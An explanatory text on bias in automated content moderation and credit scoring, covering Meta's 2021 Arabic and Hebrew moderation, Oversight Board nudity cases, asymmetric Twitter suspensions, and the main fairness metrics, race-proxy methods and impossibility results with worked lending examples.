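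The choice of training text can therefore shift the harm from people who read a dialect to people who write in it. Most models trained for the task, though, lost only 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 overall (on a scale of 100) on human-written text. The dialect sentences were also generated using grammatical rules, not written by actual speakers. Lucas and colleagues expect natural dialect to be harder for the models, which is plausible, but nobody has yet collected the human-written dialect disinformation needed to test this.

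### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Experiments on English text provide little evidence about how a platform moderates Arabic and Hebrew posts during a war. In May 2021, fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them, while Jewish organisations complained about antisemitic posts that stayed up. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed staff and affected people, studied internal data and published its findings in September 2022.

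BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and left up more violating content in Hebrew. Palestinians could therefore lose their own posts while Hebrew attacks on them stayed up. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the fighting. Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts, and it missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

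Several causes combined. Meta's software was probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, and posts may have gone to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold. Instagram also stopped showing #AlAqsa in search results after a contractor, copying names from an American government list of terrorist organisations, added it to a list of blocked hashtags. The government list named the Al Aqsa Brigade, but most people were using the hashtag to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Wrongful removals also led to "strikes" that restricted an account and stayed in place unless the user appealed.

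Another cause was a Meta rule, applicable to all users, that forbade praise of designated dangerous organisations, in part because American law restricts support for terrorist groups. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule more easily than Israelis could when discussing their own government. BSR found no sign that Meta intended to harm any group, and called the effect "unintentional bias". BSR's definition of this term resembles disparate impact, but does not depend on whether the rule had a sufficient justification.

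BSR published no error rates. It said that Meta's data were not good enough for formal disclosure, and that nobody knew how much violating content either population had posted. Without that information, its conclusions about wrongful removals are firmer than those about missed attacks, because reviewers can re-examine removed posts but have to search for posts that nobody flagged.

Meta has changed some of what BSR criticised. Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, and Meta (2024) said that it had replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification". But according to an article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta did not use the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments after the Hamas attack of October 2023, because it had too little data. A year after the attack, twelve civil society groups complained in a joint letter, published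 as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew.

Since November 2024, Meta has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. In the same update, it declined to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources and other priorities. Outsiders still can't learn from Meta's statistics whether it protects one group better than another.

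### A nudity rule that applies to women

Instagram's automated removal of a breast cancer post in Brazil shows another way for errors to fall on one group. A user posted the picture in October 2020 for an annual awareness campaign. According to the Oversight Board's decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, it combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook, as the company was then called, restored the post only in December, after the Board had taken the case and the campaign had ended.

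Facebook's rules restricted images of female nipples but not male ones. Even a detector that was equally accurate on every photograph could wrongly remove mostly pictures of women, because only their pictures can break this part of the rules. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but they would still fall mostly on women. The Board concluded that unreliable automation of the rule would probably burden women more, and that in this case it threatened their rights to health and free expression.

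Meta improved its software, but in October and November 2024 it wrongly removed at least 15 more breast cancer awareness posts by users in 11 countries, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). They included photographs of mastectomy scars and drawings that explained how to check for lumps. Meta restored all 15 after the Board pointed them out. The Board didn't specify whether software or people removed them, and 15 posts are not enough to estimate how common the mistake is.

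The Board had asked Meta in 2021 to audit a representative sample of its automated removals, which could have answered that question. In the Board's view, Meta never addressed the request. Meta also declined to guarantee that a person would review every appeal against an automated nudity removal, though it said people review most of these appeals.

### Whose posts come down?

Researchers outside the platforms have surveyed users about content removals. In a study published in 2021 by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, conservative, transgender and Black users reported more removals than others did. Conservatives often described losing posts that the platform considered misinformation or hate speech. Transgender respondents described losing posts about queer life that the platform had treated as "adult", and Black respondents described losing posts about racism.

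Self-reports can show that people in a group experience moderation as a frequent problem and can suggest which rules to investigate, but they are weak evidence about error rates. People who have lost posts may be more willing to answer a survey about moderation, heavy users have more posts to lose, and few people judge neutrally whether their own post broke a rule.

At least one platform has sanctioned conservatives more often than liberals. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American presidential election. Twitter suspended pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Mosleh and colleagues argue that a politically neutral rule could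 produce such a gap.

Suppose a platform suspends people who repeatedly share links to unreliable news sites. Among 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals, 200 conservatives and 50 liberals do so. The platform catches half of the offenders in each group and never suspends anyone by mistake. It therefore suspends 100 conservatives and 25 liberals, a fourfold gap, even though it applies the same rule with the same accuracy to both groups.

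Mosleh and colleagues used ratings of sites from politically balanced groups, and then from groups made up only of Republicans. Pro-Trump users still shared significantly more links to sites that these raters found untrustworthy. The test addresses an objection a conservative might raise, that if liberal fact-checkers decide which sites are unreliable, applying their list evenly only spreads their bias. If partisan ratings had created the difference in sharing, it should have disappeared when Republicans did the rating. Other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed similar patterns.

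This strongly counters the claim that a gap in suspensions is enough to prove political bias, but it does not prove that Twitter was impartial. A site's rating does not show whether a particular story on it is true, and Twitter could have treated conservatives more harshly even if they also committed more violations. Separating these two explanations would require knowing Twitter's reasons for each suspension and comparing users who had broken the same rule to the same extent.

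BSR and Mosleh et al. described a similar mechanism, in which one group was more likely to do what a rule forbade. BSR called the result unintentional bias, while the Oxford Internet Institute, presenting the Twitter study, said that such a gap was not evidence of bias in the policies. They differed partly in what they meant by bias, since BSR counted an unequal effect as bias and the Twitter researchers were asking whether the platform had favoured a side. The difference also depends on the rule, because a user can easily stop sharing links to unreliable sites, but a resident of Gaza could hardly avoid having Hamas as a government.

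## What do the main fairness metrics measure?

People who disagree about what counts as bias can at least use a fairness metric to specify which number they think should be equal for two groups. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) counts more than twenty such metrics in machine learning and finds no consensus on which to prefer.

An invented lender can illustrate the main fairness metrics. It receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Its model gives each applicant a default risk of 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 30 per cent. The table includes how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which a real lender never sees.

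| Predicted risk | Decision | Group A: applicants | Group A: would default | Group B: applicants | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Approve | 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| **20%** | Approve | 20 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| **50%** | Refuse | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| **Total** | | 100 | 20 | 100 | 30 |

Many fairness metrics compare one of these five rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
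| **Share refused** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **False positive rate** (refused, among those who would repay) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 20 of 70 (28.6%) |
| **False negative rate** (approved, among those who would default) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| **Default rate among the refused** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| **Default rate among the approved** | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |

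### Equal rates of refusal

Demographic parity requires the lender to flag the same share of each group. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "among":

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The lender fails, since it refuses 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The adverse impact ratio makes the same comparison using approvals:

P(approved | group B) ÷ P(approved | group A) = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

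A common benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, used a stricter limit of 0.90. It reasoned that a lender can build and test alternatives to an automated model fairly easily, while an employer has more trouble predicting what a different hiring test would do.

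A low ratio can also arise by chance. If the lender had approved 8 of 10 applicants from group A and 6 of 10 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but changing two decisions would have closed the gap. The monitor therefore looked for alternative models only when a disparity was both statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance, and large enough to matter in practice. The size condition matters for big lenders, because with a million applicants even a ratio of 0.995 could be statistically significant. It also stops trivial gaps from blocking improvements. A lender that refused to worsen any gap would have to reject the new model in the monitor's hypothetical example, which raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

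The ratio of two groups' favourable-decision rates is easy to misread when adverse decisions are rare. Suppose a platform leaves up 99.9 per cent of one group's posts and 99.5 per cent of another's. The ratio is 0.996, which is close to parity, but the platform removes the second group's posts at five times the rate of the first's.

Demographic parity does not depend on who repays. The hypothetical lender could achieve it by approving 20 of the refused applicants from group B at random, while still refusing people from group A with the same score. About ten of those 20 would default, and Hurlin and colleagues warn that a default probably harms a borrower far more than a refusal does.

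A variant, conditional demographic parity, compares only applicants who share certain characteristics, as the New York regulator did for the Apple Card. The invented lender passes if the auditor compares people with the same score. The variant can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so charging both the same price overcharges the women.

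### Differences in averages

Some decisions produce a number, such as an interest rate or a credit limit. For these, auditors often use the standardized mean difference:

(average for group B − average for group A) ÷ standard deviation across everyone

The standardised mean difference is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. The average predicted risk is 30 per cent in group B and 20 per cent in group A, and the standard deviation is about 16.9 percentage points, so the standardised mean difference is 10 ÷ 16.9, or 0.59. The Upstart monitor treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to matter.

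Dividing by the standard deviation puts interest rates and credit limits on a common scale, but it hides how much money is at stake. If nearly all borrowers pay the same rate, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point can look large. The metric also compares only averages, so it would miss a lender that gave half of group B very good terms and the other half very bad ones.

### Equal error rates

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

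P(flagged | would repay, group A) = P(flagged | would repay, group B)

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B)

The lender fails both conditions. It wrongly refuses reliable payers from group B more than twice as often as those from group A, and it more often lends to people from group A who will default. In lending, a looser metric called equal opportunity keeps only the first condition, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. (Papers differ in their labels. Hurlin and colleagues call a good borrower the "positive" case, so a false positive in their paper is a loan to someone who defaults.)

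Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows the lender to refuse a larger share of group B if a larger share of its members would default. It also separates the error of lending to someone who would default from the error of refusing someone who would repay. These errors have very different costs, which is a good reason to prefer equalized odds for credit scoring, as Nikita Kozodoi and colleagues did in 2022. But it depends on the false positive rate, which a lender can only estimate.

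The results also depend on the threshold. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that such metrics assess a model together with a decision rule, so a model can appear more or less fair when only the rule changes. If the invented lender refused everyone above 15 per cent, its false positive rates would rise to 32.5 per cent for group A and 74.3 per cent for group B. The adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, although every score stayed the same.

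### The same score, the same risk

Calibration means that people with the same score default equally often, whatever their group:

P(default | score, group A) = P(default | score, group B)

The lender passes perfectly. In both groups, 10 per cent of the people with a score of 10 per cent would default, and the other two scores are just as accurate. Predictive parity applies the same idea to everyone the lender flags:

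P(default | flagged, group A) = P(default | flagged, group B)

The lender also passes this test, since half of the refused applicants in each group would default. Calibration does not guarantee this result. It occurs here because all the refused applicants have the same score.

The same lender therefore fails demographic parity and equalized odds but passes calibration and predictive parity. The metrics conflict because the groups have different base rates, 20 and 30 per cent.

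Scores can be calibrated even if they ignore differences between individuals. Suppose the lender gave everyone in group A a score of 20 per cent and everyone in group B a score of 30 per cent, matching each group's default rate. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 25 per cent the lender would refuse all of group B, including the 70 people who would repay. Svea Ekonomi's scoring in Finland worked in much the same way, but used several traits at once.

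### Outcome tests and the problem of inframarginality

Outsiders rarely have a lender's scores, but they may be able to test for bias by comparing how its loans to each group turned out. If the lender holds group B to a stricter standard, group B's borrowers should default less often than group A's. In the example, 16.7 per cent of group B's borrowers default, against 12.5 per cent of group A's. By this test, the lender would appear to have favoured group B, although it used the same accurate scores and the same threshold for everyone.

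The test fails because the threshold affects only the people near it, while the default rate is an average over everyone below it. More of group A's borrowers are far below the threshold, at 10 per cent, which pulls the group's average down. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

Comparing default rates can also hide real discrimination. Suppose the lender refuses 20 of the 40 applicants from group B with a 20 per cent risk of default, while still approving everyone from group A with that risk. Six of group B's 40 remaining borrowers then default. This rate of 15 per cent is still higher than group A's, so the test would still suggest favouritism towards group B. The lender would have to refuse 34 of the 40 group B applicants with that risk before the test suggested favouritism towards group A.

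Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, an approach they trace to the economist Gary Becker. An accurate lender charges riskier borrowers more, so it should earn about the same from each group on average. Suppose the invented lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, loses everything if a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 8 per cent. It sets its interest rates so that:

(1 − risk) × (1 + interest rate) = 1.08

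The lender charges 20 per cent interest to borrowers with a 10 per cent risk of default, and 35 per cent to those with a 20 per cent risk. It collects $86,400 on the $80,000 it lent to group A and $64,800 on the $60,000 it lent to group B. It earns 8 per cent on its loans to each group, even though their default rates differ.

Now suppose the model overestimated the risk of some borrowers in group B, and four of the 40 paying the higher rate default instead of eight. The lender would collect $70,200 and earn 17 per cent from group B. The test would correctly show that these borrowers paid too much for their risk.

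Real borrowers repay monthly, so Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return, which is the rate *r* that satisfies:

amount lent = sum of [payment in period *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*]

The test assumes that competition pushes lenders to seek the same expected return from every borrower. A cautious lender might want 8 per cent from safe borrowers and 12 per cent from risky ones. It would then expect to earn 9 per cent from group A and 10.7 per cent from group B without misjudging anyone. An auditor therefore also has to check which group is riskier or what returns the lender sought.

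A lender could also earn higher profits by charging more to people who are less likely to shop around. Coots and colleagues argue that the test should detect this, since American courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. A more serious weakness is that the test covers only loans the lender made. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly, and still pass.

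### Rankings of posts

Platforms and websites use the same moderation model with different thresholds, so a metric tied to one threshold may tell them little. One such metric, which the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) attributes to Dixon and colleagues, adds up how far each group's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

sum over groups of |overall false positive rate − group's false positive rate|

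The loan example gives 7.5 + 8.6, or 16.1 percentage points. The sum doesn't show which group is worse off, and it changes with the threshold.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used rankings to avoid choosing a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

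The loan table can also stand for 200 test posts. Group A's posts mention straight people, group B's mention gay people, and "would default" means "breaks the rules". Borkan and colleagues calculate three AUCs for a group, which differ in where the harmless and harmful posts come from:

| Measure | Harmless posts | Harmful posts | Value for group B | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup AUC** | about the group | about the group | 0.71 | the model confuses harmless and harmful posts about the group |
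| **BPSN AUC** | about the group | all others | 0.56 | false positives for the group |
| **BNSP AUC** | all others | about the group | 0.85 | false negatives for the group |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". The value of 0.56 means that harmless posts about gay people score nearly as high as rule-breaking posts about straight people. The scores are still perfectly calibrated. They are higher on average for posts about gay people because those posts break the rules more often in this example. Real data can have the same imbalance. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of 1.8 million comments, raters judged 8 per cent of all comments toxic, but 28 per cent of those that mentioned homosexuality. A low BPSN AUC therefore shows where wrongful removals are likely, but it does not prove that the model's risk estimates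 are wrong.

The measures revealed a bias in Perspective, which is made by Jigsaw, Borkan and colleagues' employer. On simple test sentences, its first model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for the word "homosexual", meaning that harmless sentences with the word scored above toxic sentences without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model could tell toxic from harmless when both sentences contained the word, but it scored all of them too high. A later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

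Two further measures, the average equality gaps, compare harmless posts with other harmless posts, and harmful posts with other harmful posts:

½ − P(a post about others scores higher than a post about the group)

A gap of zero means neither group tends to score higher, and a positive gap means the group's posts tend to score higher. For harmless posts in the example, the gap is +0.21. These measures detect shifts too small to affect the AUCs. All five metrics can miss a group whose scores are more spread out around the same average, and none measures the error rates at the threshold a platform uses.

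### Changing only the group

The substitution test, which Hartmann and colleagues ran on five commercial services, measures whether the name of a group changes a score by itself:

average gap = average of (score with "gay" − score with "straight")

Suppose an auditor takes the 80 harmless posts about straight people, changes "straight" to "gay", and scores them again. If the model now flags 24 of them instead of 10, the word alone has raised the false positive rate from 12.5 to 30 per cent. That would be enough to explain the higher rate among the real posts about gay people. If the scores don't change, the difference must come from something else in the posts.

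The groups' base rates do not matter because the auditor compares each sentence with a copy that names a different group. But changing the group can also change what the sentence means. "Gay couples won the right to marry" describes a historical event, but the sentence makes no sense if "gay" is replaced with "straight".

Borkan and colleagues made 77,000 simple examples by filling sentence templates with 50 identity terms. They found more bias, and more variation between groups, in real comments than in these examples. Writers also refer to groups without using a listed term, as in "same-sex marriage", and a test that replaces words from a list will miss those references.

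The AUC measures also treat the human labels as correct. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, instead examined whose labels a model's predictions match. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and a label. If a model gives a post an 80 per cent probability of being hateful, its score is 0.04 against the label "hateful" and 0.64 against "not hateful". They subtracted the score for the majority's label from the score for each annotator's own label, and compared the results by the annotators' sex and ethnicity. Some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence, which accuracy alone would not reveal. The method compares annotators, so it can't show whether a model wrongly removes more posts by or about a particular group.

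### What if nobody recorded race?

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each one. American lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often estimate it from names and addresses by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, explained its version with the example of someone called Smith who lives in California. In simplified form, the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) has three steps:

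1. Look up the surname in a census list. Among Americans called Smith, 22.22 per cent are Black and 73.35 per cent are white.
2. Find the share of each racial group's adult population that lives in the applicant's area. California has 6.03 per cent of Black adults and 7.91 per cent of white adults. (In practice, the area is usually a neighbourhood.)
3. For each of six racial and ethnic groups, multiply the two figures. Then divide each product by the sum of all six.

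P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ sum of these products over all groups

The result is a 16.6 per cent probability that this Smith is Black and a 72 per cent probability that he or she is white.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. In 95 per cent of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the method gave the Black applicant a higher estimated probability of being Black. The method was much weaker for American Indians and multiracial people. The test left out about 12 per cent of the original sample, nearly always because the applicant's surname was not on the census list.

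Some BISG errors follow a pattern. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname list omits many of their rarer surnames. BISG also assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) proposes using voter files to correct for this. According to research cited in *STRATA* (2025), BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white.

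The auditor still has to turn probabilities into a disparity, and this step can introduce a large error of its own. Suppose names and addresses divide the invented lender's 200 applicants into two lists of 100. The first list contains 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the second contains the reverse. The auditor knows these proportions but not who is who. If the lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B on both lists, it approves 76 people on the first and 64 on the second. The auditor has three options:

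| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification:** assign everyone to their most likely group | 76% | 64% | 0.84 |
| **Weighting:** count each person as 80% of one group and 20% of the other | 73.6% | 66.4% | 0.90 |
| **Regression:** find the two approval rates that would produce 76 and 64 approvals | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |

Only regression gives the true ratio. The other two methods mix the groups, which makes them look more alike. Classification can also miscount the groups when the auditor requires a high probability. In the CFPB's test, counting only people with at least an 80 per cent probability of being Hispanic underestimated the number of Hispanic people by 25 per cent.

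*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) explains when each method works. Weighting is reliable only if race and approval are unrelated among people with the same name and address, which is rarely plausible. Regression requires names and addresses to be unrelated to approval among people of the same race. If a lender takes account of neighbourhood incomes, this condition fails, but the auditor can then estimate race from surnames alone, though the results are less precise. In a test based on Los Angeles mortgage data, regression with better-matched race estimates reduced the typical error in the Black-white ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) develops a related correction that reduced errors by up to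 84 per cent in a test on North Carolina voters.

The monitor used weighting for the Upstart results, so its ratios may have been too close to 1, and a group that appeared to be above 0.90 may have been below it. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which the racial gap in approvals was 1.4 percentage points using weighted BISG estimates and 2.3 using estimates of race from images.

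### Testing for chance and finding the inputs responsible

Even an auditor who knows everyone's group has to decide whether a gap could be chance. Hurlin and colleagues propose one test for all the main metrics, including demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. It compares the number of people in each category with the number the auditor would expect if the metric held:

sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

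The invented lender refuses 60 people in total, so under demographic parity the auditor would expect it to refuse 30 and approve 70 in each group. It actually refuses 20 in one group and 40 in the other, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 9.5. If parity held, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. For equalized odds, the auditor calculates the statistic separately for people who would repay and people who would default, then adds the results. The total is 7.4, above the corresponding threshold of 5.99. For calibration, the statistic is zero because the two groups' default rates match at every score.

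Passing the test does not prove that a model is fair. Hurlin and colleagues applied it to 1,000 German loans, only 310 of them to women. Several models that did not use gender passed every metric, although a calibrated model cannot fully satisfy all of them when base rates differ. The researchers explain that the test allows for uncertainty in a finite sample. A small sample can therefore hide a real gap. Small changes in training settings also affected the result, with one decision tree failing nearly every metric after such a change.

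When a model fails, the researchers look for the inputs responsible. They give every applicant the same value for one input, such as savings, and leave everything else unchanged. They recalculate the decisions and repeat the test for each possible value. If the model passes at any value, they call that input a "candidate variable". Suppose the invented lender would approve 75 people from group A and 68 from group B if everyone had the same savings. The sum for demographic parity would fall from 9.5 to 1.2, so savings would be a candidate.

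For the decision tree that failed, the method found six candidates. One was whether the applicant had a telephone, which was only weakly related to gender and to default. An auditor who checked each input separately for a link to gender could easily have missed it. Hurlin and colleagues explain that inputs can reveal gender in combination, and that holding one of them constant can break the combination.

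But an input can qualify as a cause of the disparity for a trivial reason. If giving everyone high savings led the lender to approve all 200 applicants, the gap would disappear because the model no longer distinguished between applicants. An auditor therefore needs to check how accurate the model remains before concluding that savings caused the disparity.

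## Why can one score be fair by one metric and unfair by another?

The invented lender passed some fairness metrics and failed others because its two groups had different base rates. When base rates differ, holding some other rates equal across the groups makes others unequal, as simple arithmetic shows.

Take a lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 20 per cent would default, and in the second 40 per cent. The lender's system works equally well for both groups in two respects. It misses 25 per cent of the people who would default, and 60 per cent of its refusals are correct. (Statisticians call this second figure the positive predictive value, or PPV.)

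| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Would default** | 200 | 400 |
| **Correctly refused** (75% of those) | 150 | 300 |
| **Refused in total** (60% of them correctly) | 250 | 500 |
| **Wrongly refused** | 100 | 200 |
| **Would repay** | 800 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 12.5% | 33.3% |

A reliable applicant has a one in eight chance of refusal in the first group and a one in three chance in the second. The second group has twice as many defaulters, so it has twice as many refusals and twice as many wrongful refusals. Those wrongful refusals are also spread across fewer reliable applicants.

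The same steps work for any numbers. Write *p* for the base rate, *N* for the size of the group, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

correct refusals = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR)

wrongful refusals = correct refusals × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

people who would repay = *N* × (1 − *p*)

The false positive rate is the second line divided by the third, and *N* cancels out:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

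If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ, unless the system never refuses anyone wrongly or never catches a defaulter. To bring the second group's rate down to 12.5 per cent, the lender would have to change that group's PPV or FNR. Raising the share of correct refusals to 80 per cent while catching as many defaulters would require better information about the applicants. If the share stayed at 60 per cent, the lender would have to approve 72 per cent of that group's defaulters.

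In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both statements were true. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

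Moderation systems face the same constraint. In Borkan and colleagues' collection, the base rate of toxic comments was 8 per cent overall but 28 per cent among those that mentioned homosexuality. If a system caught three quarters of the toxic comments in both sets, and 90 per cent of its removals in both were correct, it would wrongly remove 0.7 per cent of harmless comments overall and 3.2 per cent of harmless comments that mentioned homosexuality.

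### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns decisions made at a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions, put here in terms of loans:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 20 per cent of the people scored at 20 per cent default.
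2. People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would default. By conditions 2 and 3, both groups share these values. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. That average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*:

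*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = *x* ÷ (1 − *y* + *x*)

Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is when the divisor is zero, which requires *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Prediction is then perfect, because every defaulter has a score of 100 per cent and everyone else has a score of zero.

The invented lender, with 100 applicants from each group, has calibrated scores and base rates of 20 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. It therefore has to fail at least one of the other two conditions, and it fails both. Reliable payers average a risk score of 17 per cent in group A and 26 per cent in group B, while defaulters average 32 and 39 per cent.

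The two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are of little use to lenders or platforms. Nobody predicts defaults perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but the simplest way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so the same conflict arises when a loan officer estimates risk by instinct.

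Later work measures how much unfairness has to remain. For a calibrated score, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) sets a minimum for the gaps between the groups' average scores:

difference in base rates × average prediction error

For the invented lender, the minimum gap is 10 percentage points × 0.27, or 2.7 points. Its actual gap is 8.5 points, if the gaps among defaulters and reliable payers are weighted by their shares of group B. A real score's gap can therefore be well above the minimum.

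Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact total, which they call the "total unfairness budget". It applies to models that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

mean squared error × (group B's share of defaulters − group B's share of reliable payers)

The lender's budget is 0.159 × (0.60 − 0.47), or about 0.021. A developer can divide this total between miscalibration within groups and unequal errors across them, but can't remove it without making better predictions. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness methods largely exchanged one violation for another, and those that lowered accuracy tended to increase the total. These results are a good reason to look for better information before adjusting a model's outputs.

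### Credit scores that fail both tests

American credit files do not record race, which makes these tests hard to run on real scores. For *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) therefore linked credit records to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They studied VantageScore 4.0, which uses the same scale as FICO, with higher scores meaning lower risk. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people.

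Among people with the same score of 650 in 2016, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the next four years, compared with 52 per cent of Hispanic people, 47 per cent of white people and 39 per cent of Asian people. The score therefore underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The gap in average scores was large, but it understated the gap in later delinquency. The Federal Reserve Board had found the same pattern in data from 2003 and 2004.

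The result reverses if the comparison starts from the outcome. These are the average scores in 2016 of people born between 1978 and 1985:

| Payments from 2016 to 2020 | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never 90 days behind** | 735 | 660 | 75 |
| **90 days behind at least once** | 591 | 552 | 39 |

Black people who avoided serious arrears had started with much lower scores than white people who did the same. The difference has practical consequences, since lenders class scores from 601 to 660 as "near prime" and scores from 661 to 780 as "prime". (Bakker and colleagues also report a gap of 16 points among people with no late payments at all between 1997 and 2020. But they put the average white score in that group at 551, below the average for people who fell seriously behind, so this figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.)

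The score favours Black borrowers by the first test and disadvantages them by the second. Correcting one problem would make the other worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score used the predictive information in race, the gap between average Black and white scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130. Reliable Black borrowers would then presumably score even lower relative to reliable white borrowers. The same conflict appears with class. At a score of 650, 54 per cent of people from the poorest fifth of families later fell seriously behind on payments, compared with 43 per cent from the richest fifth. Yet among people who didn't fall behind on payments, those from the poorest families had scores 41 points lower.

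VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, reported in 2022 that people with the same score fell behind on payments at nearly the same rate regardless of race. It had no data on individuals' race, so it relied on the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result with the same method and concluded that the ZIP-code estimates were the main reason the company found no bias.

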